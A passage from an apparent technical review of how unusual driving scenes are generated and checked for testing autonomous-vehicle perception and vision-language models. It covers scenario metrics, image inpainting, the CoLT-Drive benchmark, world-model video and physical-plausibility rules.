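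Some of the resulting scenes contain familiar objects in unusual arrangements, such as an overturned vehicle in the car's lane or a parade that fills the road. Others show dense fog or a sudden lane change, which are different problems. The language model can describe almost anything, but the pruning in step 5 limits the tests to scenes that can be built from the simulator's asset library.

Later work has concentrated on the translation in step 6. In *Automated Generation of Test Scenarios for Autonomous Driving Using LLMs*, Danso and Büker (2025) start from a description of the conditions in which a car is meant to operate and have a language model write scripts that CARLA can run. In *Agentic Generation of OpenX Files from Natural Language Descriptions*, Vargas Rivero, Bock and Menken (2025) have the model write in a small language with a strict grammar. A program called a parser checks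 the file against the grammar, and the model revises it until it is correct. Ordinary code then converts the file to a standard scenario format.

A grammatically correct file can still describe an impossible scene, such as a truck floating above the road. The system by Vargas Rivero and colleagues has an optional second agent that does a basic check of what the file describes. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that scenarios from language models can read well but violate physical constraints, for instance by giving a vehicle a path it couldn't drive. They also report that earlier surveys agree that there are no standard measures of scenario quality.

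### Can VLMs handle the proposed scenes?

Aasi and colleagues showed three vision-language models from 2024 the first, middle and last frames of each simulated scene. The models had to describe the frames, identify what made the scene out-of-distribution, and choose a safe action from a list. The car then carried out the chosen action in CARLA.

| Model | Identified the unusual feature | Chose a safe action |
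|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 52% |

All three models were better at explaining a scene than at deciding what to do in it. They were worst at identifying vehicles driving the wrong way, perhaps because three still frames show little of how a vehicle moves. As in the test by Loukas and colleagues, the results cover no normal scenes, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. GPT-4o also had an advantage because it had generated the scenarios it was tested on.

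*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) presents a more recent test, for models that produce both driving actions and text. It adds hazards such as fires, vehicles going the wrong way and fallen cyclists to 66 real driving scenes. The hazards draw on Waymo's classification of rare events in real traffic. An automated judge scores the model's stated reasoning separately, and the model passes only if its text identifies the hazard and states a suitable reaction.

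### Measuring how unusual a description is

Aasi and colleagues also wanted to measure how far their scenarios were from ordinary driving. They turned each description into an embedding, and did the same with descriptions from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Their score for a generated scene g is

OOD-ness(g) = minimum over reference scenes r of cos(g, r)

where cos is cosine similarity. Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank (2025), in *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation*, replace the minimum with a maximum:

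Originality(g) = maximum over reference scenes r of cos(g, r)

The OOD-ness formula uses the reference scene least similar to the new scene, and the originality formula uses the most similar one. In both formulas, a lower similarity means the new scene is more unusual. The table applies both formulas to two invented scenes, with a reference set that contains only scenes A and B.

| Generated scene | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | OOD-ness formula | Originality formula |
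|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Scene unlike A or B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The near-copy gets the higher OOD-ness score because it differs so much from B. Even an exact copy of A would score 0.3. A large, varied reference set makes this worse, since almost any scene will differ greatly from something in it. The originality formula ranks the scenes correctly and fits the definition of OOD better.

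Aasi and colleagues probably didn't calculate their reported results with the formula they print. They report scores of −0.953 for ordinary nuScenes descriptions, −0.69 for scenarios from the 77-node tree and −0.765 for the 130 simulated ones, with higher scores meaning more unusual. But by their own diversity measure, the average nuScenes description has a similarity of only 0.781 to its closest neighbour, so its similarity to the least similar description, which the printed formula uses, can't be 0.953. The scores make more sense as the negative of the highest similarity, although the two nuScenes figures would then have to come from different samples. If the scores were calculated that way, the criticism by Hubert and colleagues applies to the printed formula but not to the results.

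To measure diversity within a set of generated scenes, Aasi and colleagues compare each scene with its most similar neighbour in the set, while Hubert and colleagues compare it with its least similar one. The first method seems better. Suppose that a set contains 99 copies of one scene and a single different scene with a similarity of 0.3 to the copies. The average highest similarity is 0.993, which reveals the repetition, but the average lowest similarity is 0.3, so one outlier makes the whole set look varied. Hubert and colleagues object that using the highest similarity penalises large sets, since adding a scene can raise the other scenes' highest similarities but never lower them, which is a reason to compare sets of equal size.

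Aasi and colleagues lost most of the added variety, by their own measure, when they pruned the tree. The average similarity to the closest neighbour was about 0.64 for scenarios in the full tree, 0.762 for those simulated after pruning, and 0.781 for ordinary driving.

Text-based similarity scores can also be high when a small change makes a scene anomalous. "A stop sign stands by the road" and "a stop sign lies on the road" share most of their words, but only the second describes an anomaly. Hubert and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing each scene into five layers: the road, its surroundings, temporary changes, moving and movable objects, and the environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google VLM, described ten nuScenes scenes in this form and then edited one layer at a time. The average similarity between an edited scene and the closest original was 0.97 to 0.98 for whole scenes and 0.83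 to 0.91 for individual layers. These numbers are still hard to interpret because no two descriptions in the experiments had a similarity below 0.7.

They also tried a simpler score that counts the objects of each type in a layer. A layer with two vehicles, one pedestrian and one inanimate object becomes (2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), where the zeros are the counts of cyclists, animals and other objects. Like NPMI, this score ignores arrangement, so an overturned truck counts the same as an upright one.

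### Small changes checked by logical rules

Gemini's edits changed more than they should have. The layer for moving and movable objects held an average of 6.4 objects in the original scenes but only 2.7 in the edited ones, because Gemini left some out or grouped several cars into a single entry. The original scenes are therefore poor matched controls for the edited ones.

Bozzato, Eiter and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reasoning for Scene Generation*, use logic instead of a language model to keep such changes small. Their program starts from a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in a scene and their properties. It also uses an ontology, which defines classes and states rules about them, for example that every child is a human. A new scene must meet two conditions and should keep its changes to a minimum:

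- It is realistic, meaning that it does not contradict the ontology.
- It is interesting, meaning that it contains a feature that an engineer suspects the perception system handles badly.
- It is similar to the original, meaning that it has the lowest possible cost in changes.

In one example, the engineer wants a rolling container in a scene without people, because the container may move unpredictably. The original scene has two children, a car and an unclassified object. The program removes both children and turns the unclassified object into a rolling container. Each addition or deletion counts as one change, so the total is three, the minimum possible. For a real scene with more than 300 objects and five such requests, the solver took about 0.67 seconds.

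The rules can have exceptions. A dog might not count as a dangerous animal by default, but a more specific context can override this. Similarly, a rule that traffic lights don't move could have an exception for trucks that transport them. Without that exception, the program might reject this semantic anomaly as unrealistic.

The prototype can't yet produce most of the arrangements studied in this field. Bozzato and colleagues define costs for moving an object or changing its properties, but they implemented only additions and deletions, so the program could add a stop sign to a scene but not tip it over. It outputs only descriptions, which the team did not turn into images or use to test a detector. It checks realism against the rules in the ontology, so it will accept any impossible scene that no rule forbids.

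### Flat scores and repeated ideas

A search makes little progress when its score doesn't change. Suppose that Apollo mistakes a bin for a pedestrian but drives past it normally. The score for breaking a law may stay the same despite the error, and then it wouldn't guide the search toward that layout. A billboard with a stop sign poses a similar problem if the car either ignores the picture or brakes for it. The detector's confidence in the sign would be a more gradual score, like the one Alcorn and colleagues used to find misleading poses, but it would guide the search toward perception errors whether or not they affect the driving.

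Language models do not need a score, but they may keep proposing the same well-known oddities. The evidence for this is indirect and mixed. In experiments by Hubert and colleagues, the average similarity between a generated description and its closest neighbour was 0.97 to 0.99. Gemini may have repeated itself, but the edits were also based on the same ten original scenes, and the embedding model gave high similarities to everything. Asking for ten scenes in one prompt produced slightly more variety than asking ten separate times, perhaps because the model could take its earlier scenes into account.

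The figures from Aasi and colleagues suggest that their scenarios were not heavily repetitive. The average similarity to the closest neighbour was 0.635 in a set of 10 scenarios and 0.642 in a set of 1,000. Heavy repetition should have raised it much more. Such a small increase is surprising even for a varied set, because a scenario has far more chances of a close match among 999 others than among 9.

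Neither study compares its proposed scenes with unusual scenes that people have already published. Researchers could do this by asking a language model for 1,000 unusual scenes, reducing each one to its objects and their relation, and counting the distinct combinations. They could then check how many of these combinations appear in news reports or in existing collections, such as the 112 pairs by Adejumo and colleagues. If most do, a VLM trained on the same web pages as the language model may recognise the scenes because both models saw them in training.

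## Edited camera images and generated video

A generative model can edit a real camera image to add objects for which nobody has built a 3D model, so tests aren't limited to a simulator's asset library. The street around the objects is also real. Unlike in a simulator, however, the labels aren't automatic, so a person or a program has to check what the edited image contains.

### Pasting in cars and people from other recordings

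An early method reduced the checking by copying only objects that already had labels. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, borrowed the idea of fuzzing, in which testers feed a program large numbers of altered inputs. Each of their tests consists of a street photograph from Cityscapes and a map that gives the correct class of every pixel. An edit changes both. To add a car, the program works as follows:

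1. It picks a base photograph that contains a road, and a fully visible car from another photograph.
2. It checks that the vanishing point, where the edges of a straight road seem to meet, lies in the same quarter of both pictures. This keeps the perspective roughly consistent.
3. It checks that the lower left corner of the car's box would be on the road, and that the car's median brightness is within about 2% of the area it will cover.
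4. It copies the car to the same pixel position in the base photograph and writes "car" into the same pixels of the map.

If a check fails, the program tries another car. A test takes about 0.6 seconds to generate, whereas labelling a street photograph by hand for one driving benchmark took more than 90 minutes on average.

Keeping the pixel position gives the car a believable size without a 3D model, but it also keeps the car's recorded pose. The method can put a car in front of objects not usually seen with cars, or by chance on the wrong side of a road, but it can't tip the car over. Woodlief and colleagues hoped to eventually create overturned and crashed vehicles. They didn't implement moving an object within its own scene because the rendering methods of the time could move it only a few metres and rotate it only a few degrees. They tried removing a car, but the road drawn in its place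 still showed traces of it.

The team generated 150,000 test images: 50,000 with an added car, 50,000 with an added pedestrian and 50,000 with a repainted car. They ran all of them through five segmentation networks that ranked high on the Cityscapes leaderboard. A network failed a test if its share of correctly labelled pixels was at least 1 percentage point lower than on the original photograph. The networks failed 1,210 of 750,000 runs, or 0.16%. Added cars caused 877 of the failures, added pedestrians 280 and new paint 53. The two networks with the best leaderboard scores accounted for more than half of the failures.

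The error was often in something other than the added object. In one image, a pasted pedestrian covered part of a bus, and the network relabelled the bus as a train.

Many failures were false because the edited scene could not exist. The program adds no shadows, and it once pasted a car on top of a person walking a dog. The three researchers inspected every image with a drop of 5 points or more and a tenth of those with smaller drops. They counted a failure as false if any of them judged it false. The table shows the share of false failures, with a dash where a network had no drops of that size.

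| Network | Drop of 1 to 5 points | Drop of 5 to 10 points | Drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | – |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | – |

These rates apply only to images on which a network failed, not to all 150,000. A search for failures tends to collect bad edits, since an impossible picture is more likely to confuse a network. For example, if 10% of 100,000 edits are impossible, and a network fails on 1% of those but only 0.1% of the good ones, it fails on 100 impossible images and 90 good ones. More than half of its failures are then false, even though 90% of the edits are good. The same effect could explain why the large drops include more false failures than the small ones for four of the five networks.

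### Inpainting step by step

Inpainting replaces a chosen region of an image with content made by a generative model, so the new object doesn't have to come from another recording. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, use it to put unusual objects into street photographs. For a penguin, the steps are:

1. Choose a region. The program selects either a labelled object, such as a car, or a box at a random place on free road.
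2. Write a prompt. ChatGPT supplied a list of objects that are unusual in a street scene, including household items and animals, and the program draws "penguin" from it.
3. Generate. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, receives a crop somewhat larger than the box, so that it can match the surroundings, and redraws the region.
4. Paste back. The program returns the crop to the original photograph.
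5. Correct the labels. Grounding DINO, the phrase-driven detector that also audited STRANGE-Bench, looks at the region and reports what is there.

The last step is necessary because image generators do not always follow the prompt. When prompted to replace a car with a penguin, Stable Diffusion may draw another car. Checking only that some object fills the box would miss this error, so the program prompts Grounding DINO with both names, "penguin . car". If the detector finds a penguin, the program fits the box tightly around it and labels it as OOD. If it finds a car, the program restores the original pixels and label. If it finds nothing, the program deletes the box. Because of the restored cases, the finished set has 11% fewer inserted objects than attempted insertions.

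Ilyas and colleagues used the edited images to fine-tune detectors with one extra class for all OOD objects, then tested the detectors on real images. Their main training set has 10,702 images with 15,604 inserted objects. A detector trained only on the ordinary classes found 142 of the 557 obstacles in the RoadObstacle test set, counting detections under any class name. The same type of detector trained on edited images found 474, but its average precision on ordinary objects fell slightly, from 42.2 to 40.6.

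A bad edit in a test produces a false failure that someone can inspect, but in training the detector learns something wrong from it without anyone noticing. Ilyas and colleagues found that label quality mattered more than the number or kind of inserted objects, which supports the effort they put into the last step.

### From an unusual object to an unusual relation

Most objects on a list of this kind, such as a penguin, are unknown objects for a detector trained on street scenes. A semantic anomaly would need a prompt like "a stop sign lying flat on the road".

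The first four steps would stay the same, but the label check would no longer work. Grounding DINO could confirm that the region contains a stop sign, but it would probably accept an upright sign as readily as a fallen one. To replace a car with the same car on its side, the program would have to use the prompt "car . car". A single OOD label would also be wrong, because the detector should still classify a fallen stop sign as a stop sign. The labels would have to record the relation separately.

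The generator may make the problem worse because it was trained on photographs in which stop signs stand on poles, so it will probably tend to add a pole. Catching this requires a checker that can judge pose. *Rotated, but How Far?* found that open VLMs are poor at judging how far an object has turned, so a person is probably the safest checker for now.

### CoLT-Drive

*CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark made by inserting 50 types of object into 29 photographs of ordinary driving. People reviewed every image. Some of the objects are familiar but out of place or in an odd pose, such as a fire truck that blocks the lane, a fallen bicycle or a kneeling road worker. Others, such as a propane tank or a boulder, would be unknown to most detectors.

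A Google image model from the Gemini 3 family edited the photographs. Annotators first marked the left, centre and right of the lane in each photograph, so that the object's position did not depend on how the model interpreted a phrase such as "left of the lane". The model then received the coordinates and an instruction to insert one object and leave everything else unchanged. If the result was poor, the next attempt started from the original photograph, because repeated edits would gradually change the rest of the picture.

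A further edit removed the background vehicles from each finished image, giving 1,768 pairs, or 3,536 images. The pairs test whether a model reacts to the inserted object or to the surrounding traffic, such as a car ahead that is already braking. They aren't matched control scenes, because both versions contain the inserted object. Six contrasts set in the same streets are closer to matched controls. Each compares two objects that look alike but require different reactions, such as a pothole and a dark stain on the road, or an upright cardboard box and a flat piece of cardboard.

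Each model receives an image, the car's recent motion and a navigation command. It outputs one action for speed, such as "slow down", and one for steering, such as "nudge left". Three reviewers listed the acceptable combinations for each image with traffic. Their lists were identical for 78.5% of the images, and they settled the rest by discussion. A model's score is the share of its combinations that appear on the final lists, so the benchmark measures how well a model chooses actions, not how well it detects objects.

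GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, scored 83.0% overall. Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, scored 59.3%. Qwen3-VL-2B, an open VLM small enough to run on a car's computer, scored 50.3%, and an adapted version of it scored 60.8%. The table breaks down the results for the images with traffic.

| Inserted objects | Usual reaction | GPT-5.5 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B, adapted |
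|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and animals | Slow down, yield or stop | 91.7% | 99.7% | 36.2% | 82.5% |
| Rigid objects, such as a ladder | Slow down and steer around | 64.8% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 22.2% |
| Road hazards, such as an oil spill | Slow down and steer around | 79.3% | 27.6% | 35.6% | 37.9% |
| Full blockages, such as a fallen tree | Slow down, then stop | 81.0% | 66.6% | 38.3% | 69.7% |
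| Harmless things, such as a plastic bag | Little or no reaction | 91.5% | 85.8% | 91.0% | 83.7% |

Alpamayo's scores of 99.7% and 13.8% are both consistent with a model that slows down and stays in its lane regardless of the scene. That response suits a pedestrian or a distant fallen tree, and reviewers often accepted it for harmless objects, but it is wrong for a ladder that the car should steer around. The adapted Qwen model answers "slow down" in 84.7% of cases, and it scores lower on rigid objects than it did before the adaptation. A high overall score may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to slow down.

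When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on about 200,000 samples of ordinary driving, its accuracy on ordinary driving rose from 12.4% to 58.3%, but its accuracy on the edited scenes fell from 50.3% to 32.4%. The fine-tuning had apparently overwritten some of the model's earlier learning about unusual objects. To make the adapted version, they blended the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models, then trained small additional modules on top. This version reached 52.8% on ordinary driving and 60.8% on the edited scenes.

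Removing the traffic lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 34.6% to 30.2%, which Tang and colleagues interpret as a sign that it relied on other vehicles for cues. Several general VLMs improved, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gained the most, rising from 56.1% to 61.9%. These gains are hard to interpret because reviewers could add acceptable actions for the versions without traffic but never removed any, so a model that gave the same answers could only score the same or higher. The fine-tuned model's drop is more informative because it happened despite the more lenient list, but it could still have another cause, such as flaws left by the second edit.

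Five people rated 250 edited and 75 real pictures without knowing which were which. Of the edited pictures, 228 (91.2%) had median scores of at least 4 out of 5 for both realism and plausibility. The edited pictures averaged 4.31 for realism and 4.47 for plausibility, compared with 4.58 and 4.63 for the real ones. These are good results for the finished benchmark, but the edited pictures had already passed six rounds of human review, so the scores don't show how often the editing model succeeds at the first attempt. Anyone who wants to generate thousands of scenes without review would need to know that rate.

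### Does an added hazard change the planned path?

CoLT-Drive only requires a model to name an action, while the 66-scene test in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026) requires it to plan a path for the next six seconds and give an explanation. Each scene is a photograph from German roads to which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro added one hazard. The tested models also use two seconds of history, so each hazard had to be something that could plausibly have just appeared.

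Each model plans a path for the original photograph and for the edited one. The original serves as a matched control, and the score depends on how the two plans differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also the judge. It receives both photographs, both answers, and plots of both paths and speeds, but no description of the added hazard, which it has to find by comparing the photographs. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the text, the path, and whether the two fit each other and the hazard, and only a 2 counts as a success.

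The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of scenes:

| Model | Text responds to the hazard | Path responds to the hazard | Text, path and hazard all fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for consistent reasoning | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Trained to match expert reasoning | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Trained for path accuracy alone | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

(Alpamayo's percentages fit a total of 65 scenes, probably because the judge could not score one of them.)

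The first model is the paper's own, and its reported 1.6-fold advantage over Alpamayo is a difference of five scenes to three, too few to rank the models. The low scores of all four are more informative. In one scene with an added cyclist, two models would have passed a test that checked only their text output. The model trained for path accuracy generated text saying it should slow down, then planned to speed up. Alpamayo's text said it would yield, but it steered without braking.

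There are two reasons not to treat these scores as failure rates. First, none of the models had seen AI-generated images in training, so some may have reacted to the look of the edit. The paper calls the results a directional signal. Second, the judge scores whether the plan changed, not whether it was safe. A car already braking for a junction might stop well short of a fallen cyclist without changing its plan and get no points for its path.

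The opposite error is also possible if a model's plans vary from run to run, because a random change could look like a response to the hazard. Running each model twice on the original photograph would show how large that variation is. The team used separate scenes that people had scored to adjust the judge's instructions, which should help with vague cases. But the same model drew the hazards and judged the responses, so an error in interpreting a scene during editing could recur during judging.

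### When the first frame and the layout disagree

A single edited image can't show how a scene develops as the car approaches. A world model, here a generative model that produces driving video, can continue the scene from one frame. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a report from June 2026, describes one that runs fast enough for closed-loop tests. The system draws each short piece of video from four inputs:

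- The first camera frame, which sets the appearance of the street.
- A text prompt, which describes weather, lighting and time of day.
- A layout for every frame, with lines for lanes and road edges, marks for signs and signals, and boxes for vehicles and pedestrians.
- A memory of recently generated frames.

When the driving model steers or brakes, the simulator updates the layout, and the world model generates the next frames to match. The single-camera version produces 8 frames at a time, about a quarter of a second of video, during which the car's path can't change.

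Editing the first frame, for example by inpainting an overturned truck, can create an unusual scene, but it also makes the frame conflict with the layout. The layout for the following frames still describes the original street, so it has no box where the truck lies. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that such conflicts often cause visual artifacts and inconsistent motion.

To fix this, the developers train a version of the model further so that it depends less on the boxes. During this training, they randomly delete the boxes of moving objects from the layout but keep the real video as the target. The model must then infer from the earlier frames that each object is still there and how it will probably move. At test time, an object edited into the first frame can therefore persist through the video without a box. The report includes clips of uncommon objects that keep moving plausibly.

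This makes the system more flexible but reduces control. An object without a box has no recorded position after the first frame, so researchers need a detector or a person to label the rest of the video. The simulator also has no record of the object, so it presumably can't register a collision with that object.

It is also unclear how much the remedy helps with stationary objects such as a fallen stop sign, because the developers left the boxes of parked vehicles in place. The layout normally marks where signs are. A stop sign pictured on a billboard may be easier, since the listed layout elements don't include billboards and the model must already draw them from the visual history alone.

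The single-camera version looks back over only the first frame and the previous 24, which cover less than a second. If a passing van hides the fallen sign for longer than that, the sign may look different or be gone once the van has passed. The video also becomes less realistic over time. On a standard measure of distance from real video, where lower is better, the best version went from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five. A failure late in a run is therefore harder to attribute to the unusual object than one near the start.

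Edits like these change what is in the scene. *ReinDriveGen* instead generates video in which ordinary vehicles move in unusual ways.

### Videos of the same object in two contexts

In November 2026, Adejumo and colleagues used generated video to test monitors on their 112 scenario pairs. They described each scenario using six fixed fields. The video came from Cosmos 3, a newer model in the NVIDIA family on which OmniDreams is based. The fixed fields make it easier to keep the two videos in a pair alike in everything but the context, but they don't guarantee it. If the street or lighting also differs between the videos, the pair no longer isolates the context.

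The best accuracy at judging whether the car's action suited the scene was 83.0% (195 of 235 clips), compared with 74.5% (175 clips) for the baseline.

The monitor had poor recall on missed hazards, where the car should have reacted but didn't. This is a serious weakness that the overall accuracy doesn't show. For example, if 50 of the 235 clips showed missed hazards, a monitor could overlook half of them and still reach 83.0% accuracy by judging 170 of the other 185 clips correctly. Missed hazards matter more for safety than most of the other clips, so they need a separate score.

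The errors were also unevenly spread, and about half of those made by one variant of the monitor came from a single family of scenes with a mural. A mural is a depiction, like the stop sign on the billboard, so the variant may have a general weakness with painted pictures. The errors may also be due to something peculiar to the way Cosmos 3 drew this mural. Several clips of the same mural can't distinguish these explanations, and counting them as separate tests overstates the sample size. Scoring each family once would correct the count, and adding murals with other subjects on other walls would show whether the problem is murals in general or this one.

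## Keeping generated scenes physically plausible

If a detector misses a generated stop sign that hovers half a metre above the lane, the miss is poor evidence of how the detector would perform on real roads. Researchers therefore need to remove impossible scenes from a test set, but they can't easily do this without also removing the rare but possible scenes the test is meant to cover.

### Four standards that are easily confused

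People who call a scene realistic may mean that it is physically possible, that it is likely to occur, that its objects follow placement rules, or that it looks like a photograph. A scene can meet any of these standards and fail others.

| Scene | Possible | Likely | Follows placement rules | Photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright stop sign in a CARLA street | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Photograph of a stop sign lying in the lane | Yes | No | No | Yes |
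| Photograph of a car on the sidewalk, in a city where drivers often park there | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sharp generated picture of a bin hovering 10 cm above its permitted spot | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A scene is physically plausible if it could exist under ordinary physics, however rarely it occurs. Some researchers use the word more broadly. Nachmias, Fried and Shamir (2022), in *Prediction of Scene Plausibility*, define plausibility as the probability of encountering a scene in the real world, which merges the first two standards. They took 65 3D models of rooms and changed between one and five objects at a time, producing more than 36,000 images with six kinds of change:

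- Gravity: a desk floats in the air.
- Intersection: one object passes through another.
- Pose: a chair is upside down.
- Location: a dinner plate is on the floor.
- Rotation: a computer monitor faces away from the chair.
- Size: a huge cup stands on a table.

The first two make a scene impossible, and the other four are meant to make it only improbable. All six are labeled implausible, so a model trained on these labels learns to reject improbable scenes, such as one with an upside-down chair, along with impossible ones, such as one with a floating desk.

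The pose images also include scenes that are impossible, not just improbable. When the program changes an object's location or size, it lets gravity pull the object down to a resting position. When it changes the pose, it rotates the object at random and lowers it until its lowest point is back at its original height. A chair placed this way will often balance on one corner, which a real chair can't do for long.

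Each image also has a plausibility score, which is one minus the share of the image covered by the changed objects' bounding boxes. Nachmias and colleagues chose this measure because the real probability of a scene is difficult to estimate, but it only measures how much of the picture has changed. A floating cup that covers 1% of the image therefore scores 0.99, while an upside-down armchair that covers 20% scores 0.80, even though only the floating cup is physically impossible.

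They also showed that Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of image quality, does not indicate whether scenes are physically plausible. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are more similar. The distance between two sets of plausible rooms was 38.6, and the distance between plausible and implausible sets was about 39.

People judged correctly whether a scene was plausible 92% of the time, compared with 67 to 77% for three trained models. The gap may be smaller than it looks. The models were given equal numbers of plausible and implausible images, but about three-quarters of the full dataset is implausible. If the 210 images shown to people had the same mix as the full dataset, someone who always answered "implausible" would have scored about 75%. The researchers also discarded around 70% of people's answers because the respondents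 had failed an attention check.

### What a possible scene requires

A driving scene has to meet these requirements:

- Support. Every stationary object rests on something, hangs from it or is fixed to it.
- No interpenetration. A fallen sign lies on the asphalt, not partly inside it.
- Scale. An object has a normal size for its class and looks smaller the farther away it is.
- Occlusion. Nearer objects hide more distant ones.
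- Shadows and reflections. They agree with the light in the rest of the scene, and an object touching the road has a shadow where they meet.
- Agreement between sensors. If someone edits an overturned truck into a camera image, the LiDAR recording still shows an empty lane.
- Smooth motion. Objects don't jump, merge or vanish, as they may when an edited first frame conflicts with the layout that guides a world model such as OmniDreams.
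- A believable cause. Some sequence of events, such as a storm or a crash, could have produced the arrangement.

The last requirement is partly about likelihood, because a prankster could have caused almost any stable arrangement. The cause doesn't have to be visible. For example, a truck that lost its cargo may be several kilometres away by the time the next car arrives.

Scale is easy to check on a flat road. For an upright object,

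height in the image = real height × pixels from the horizon down to its base / camera height

With the camera 1.5 m above the road, a sofa 0.9 m tall whose base is 60 pixels below the horizon should be 0.9 × 60 / 1.5 = 36 pixels tall. If its base is 150 pixels below the horizon, it should be 90 pixels tall. The top of any object 1.5 m tall should be level with the horizon, so a car of that height whose roof is well below the horizon is either too small or not standing on the road.

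### Letting objects fall into place

A physics engine is a program that calculates how objects move under gravity, contact and friction. To place a fallen sign, a researcher releases it just above the road, runs the engine until the sign stops moving, and keeps the final pose.

An object stays at rest only if its centre of mass is above its area of support, the area enclosed by the points where it touches the ground. Suppose a stop sign is balanced upside down on the edge of its plate, with the pole in the air. The plate is 75 cm across and 2 mm thick, and it is fixed to the front of a pole 6 cm thick. The area of support is a strip 31 cm long and 2 mm deep. Most of the weight is in the pole, so the centre of mass is about 2 cm behind the plate, outside the strip, and the sign topples.

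If the sign lies on its face instead, the plate and the far end of the pole both touch the road. The centre of mass is above the area between them, so the sign stays where it is.

A sign on its back can't lie flat, because the pole is underneath the plate. It rolls to one side until the plate's edge touches the road, tilting the plate by about 9 degrees. A researcher who laid the sign flat by hand would therefore be testing an impossible pose. At 20 m, a flat plate would be only about 3 pixels tall in the camera image. If the pole lies across the lane, the tilted plate is about 9 pixels tall when it tilts towards the car, and only its bare back is visible when it tilts away.

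The result of settling depends on the physical data stored with the 3D model. Simulators often use a simple box to calculate an object's collisions. If the box around this sign is 10 cm deep, the sign may stand on its edge in the simulator when a real one would fall. Settling can also remove the feature under test, for example when a leaning sign slides down and lies flat.

A support graph records what holds up each object. Nachmias and colleagues labelled each room's graph by hand as a tree, so that moving a table also moved the cups on it. For the truck with the traffic lights, the road supports the truck and the truck supports the lights, so when the program moves the truck to another lane, the lights move with it.

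A tree gives each object only one support, which isn't enough for a ladder that leans on a wall and stands on the ground. An overturned truck also needs an exception, because its loose cargo would otherwise rotate with it and stay stuck to the bed. The program should cut the link between them and let the cargo fall.

A simple rule can then reject most impossible simulator scenes. With invented thresholds, it keeps a scene only if:

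1. the support graph connects every stationary object to the ground;
2. no two objects overlap by more than 1 cm;
3. no stationary object moves more than 2 cm or turns more than 2 degrees during two seconds of simulated gravity;
4. every object's size is within the normal range for its class;
5. the camera and LiDAR positions of each object differ by less than 20 cm;
6. no moving object exceeds the speed or turning rate its class can reach;
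7. the unusual relation that the researcher wanted is still present.

A scene can meet all the conditions however rarely it occurs. The sign lying on its face meets them, but the one balanced on its edge fails the third. Occlusion and most shadows need no separate check because the simulator calculates them from the same 3D scene.

### Objects placed by image generators

An edited photograph has no 3D scene behind it, so a program can't apply most of these conditions directly. In December 2025, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ClimaOoD*, presented a method that deals with two of the requirements, position and scale. It first generates a street image from a map that marks the class of each pixel, then adds an object:

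1. It finds the drivable area in the map.
2. It samples 64 boxes in that area and makes those closer to the car larger.
3. It uses these boxes to train a detector that predicts where an object could go.
4. An image generator fills a predicted box with a requested object, such as a dog or a sofa.
5. A segmentation model outlines the object to produce the label.

The method produced 10,230 training images with 93 kinds of object, and people selected 1,200 of these images for a test set. Liu and colleagues describe a sizing step that depends on the position of the box, not on the object, so a dog and a horse in the same spot could get boxes of the same height. The sampling also doesn't check whether the object is in a stable pose.

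Removing the link between size and distance raised the FID between the generated images and real pictures of road anomalies from 175 to 190. This is weak evidence that the link makes scenes more physically plausible, because FID hardly changed when furniture floated in the indoor study. The set of real pictures is also small for a statistical comparison, at 100 images.

Training results give some further support. The table shows the share of normal pixels that two models wrongly flagged in a set of real photographs while catching 95% of the anomalous ones. All three training sets were the same size.

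| Training images | RbA | RPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted objects and unconstrained generated ones | 8.42% | 7.22% |
| ClimaOoD, city streets in clear weather only | 7.96% | 6.85% |
| ClimaOoD, all scenes and weather | 7.35% | 5.98% |

Better placement may explain the improvement from the first row to the second. The larger improvement came with more varied weather and scenes, so placement probably accounts for less than half of the total improvement.

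Generators also tend to make more physical errors as requests become stranger. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies, including one that generated road images of rare conditions. Its images showed figures with missing body parts and tornadoes on top of cars, and objects often had the wrong position or orientation. The images became more fantastical as the prompts moved further from ordinary conditions, probably because the generator had been trained on few real photographs of such conditions. Images of unusual scenes are therefore more likely to need a plausibility check.

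### How people rate generated driving video

Video adds motion to the list of things that can go wrong. Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLens*, a benchmark from December 2025, had ten people rate driving videos from six research models. For physical plausibility, the raters checked for:

- objects that jump, duplicate or disappear;
- objects that pass through each other, float or sink into the road;
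- distant objects that suddenly cover closer ones;
- shadows and reflections that flash or change abruptly.

A score of 1 meant frequent violations, 3 meant local but noticeable ones, and 10 was reserved for real footage. The raters judged realism separately. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Overall realism | Vehicle realism | Physical plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagicDrive | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.30 |
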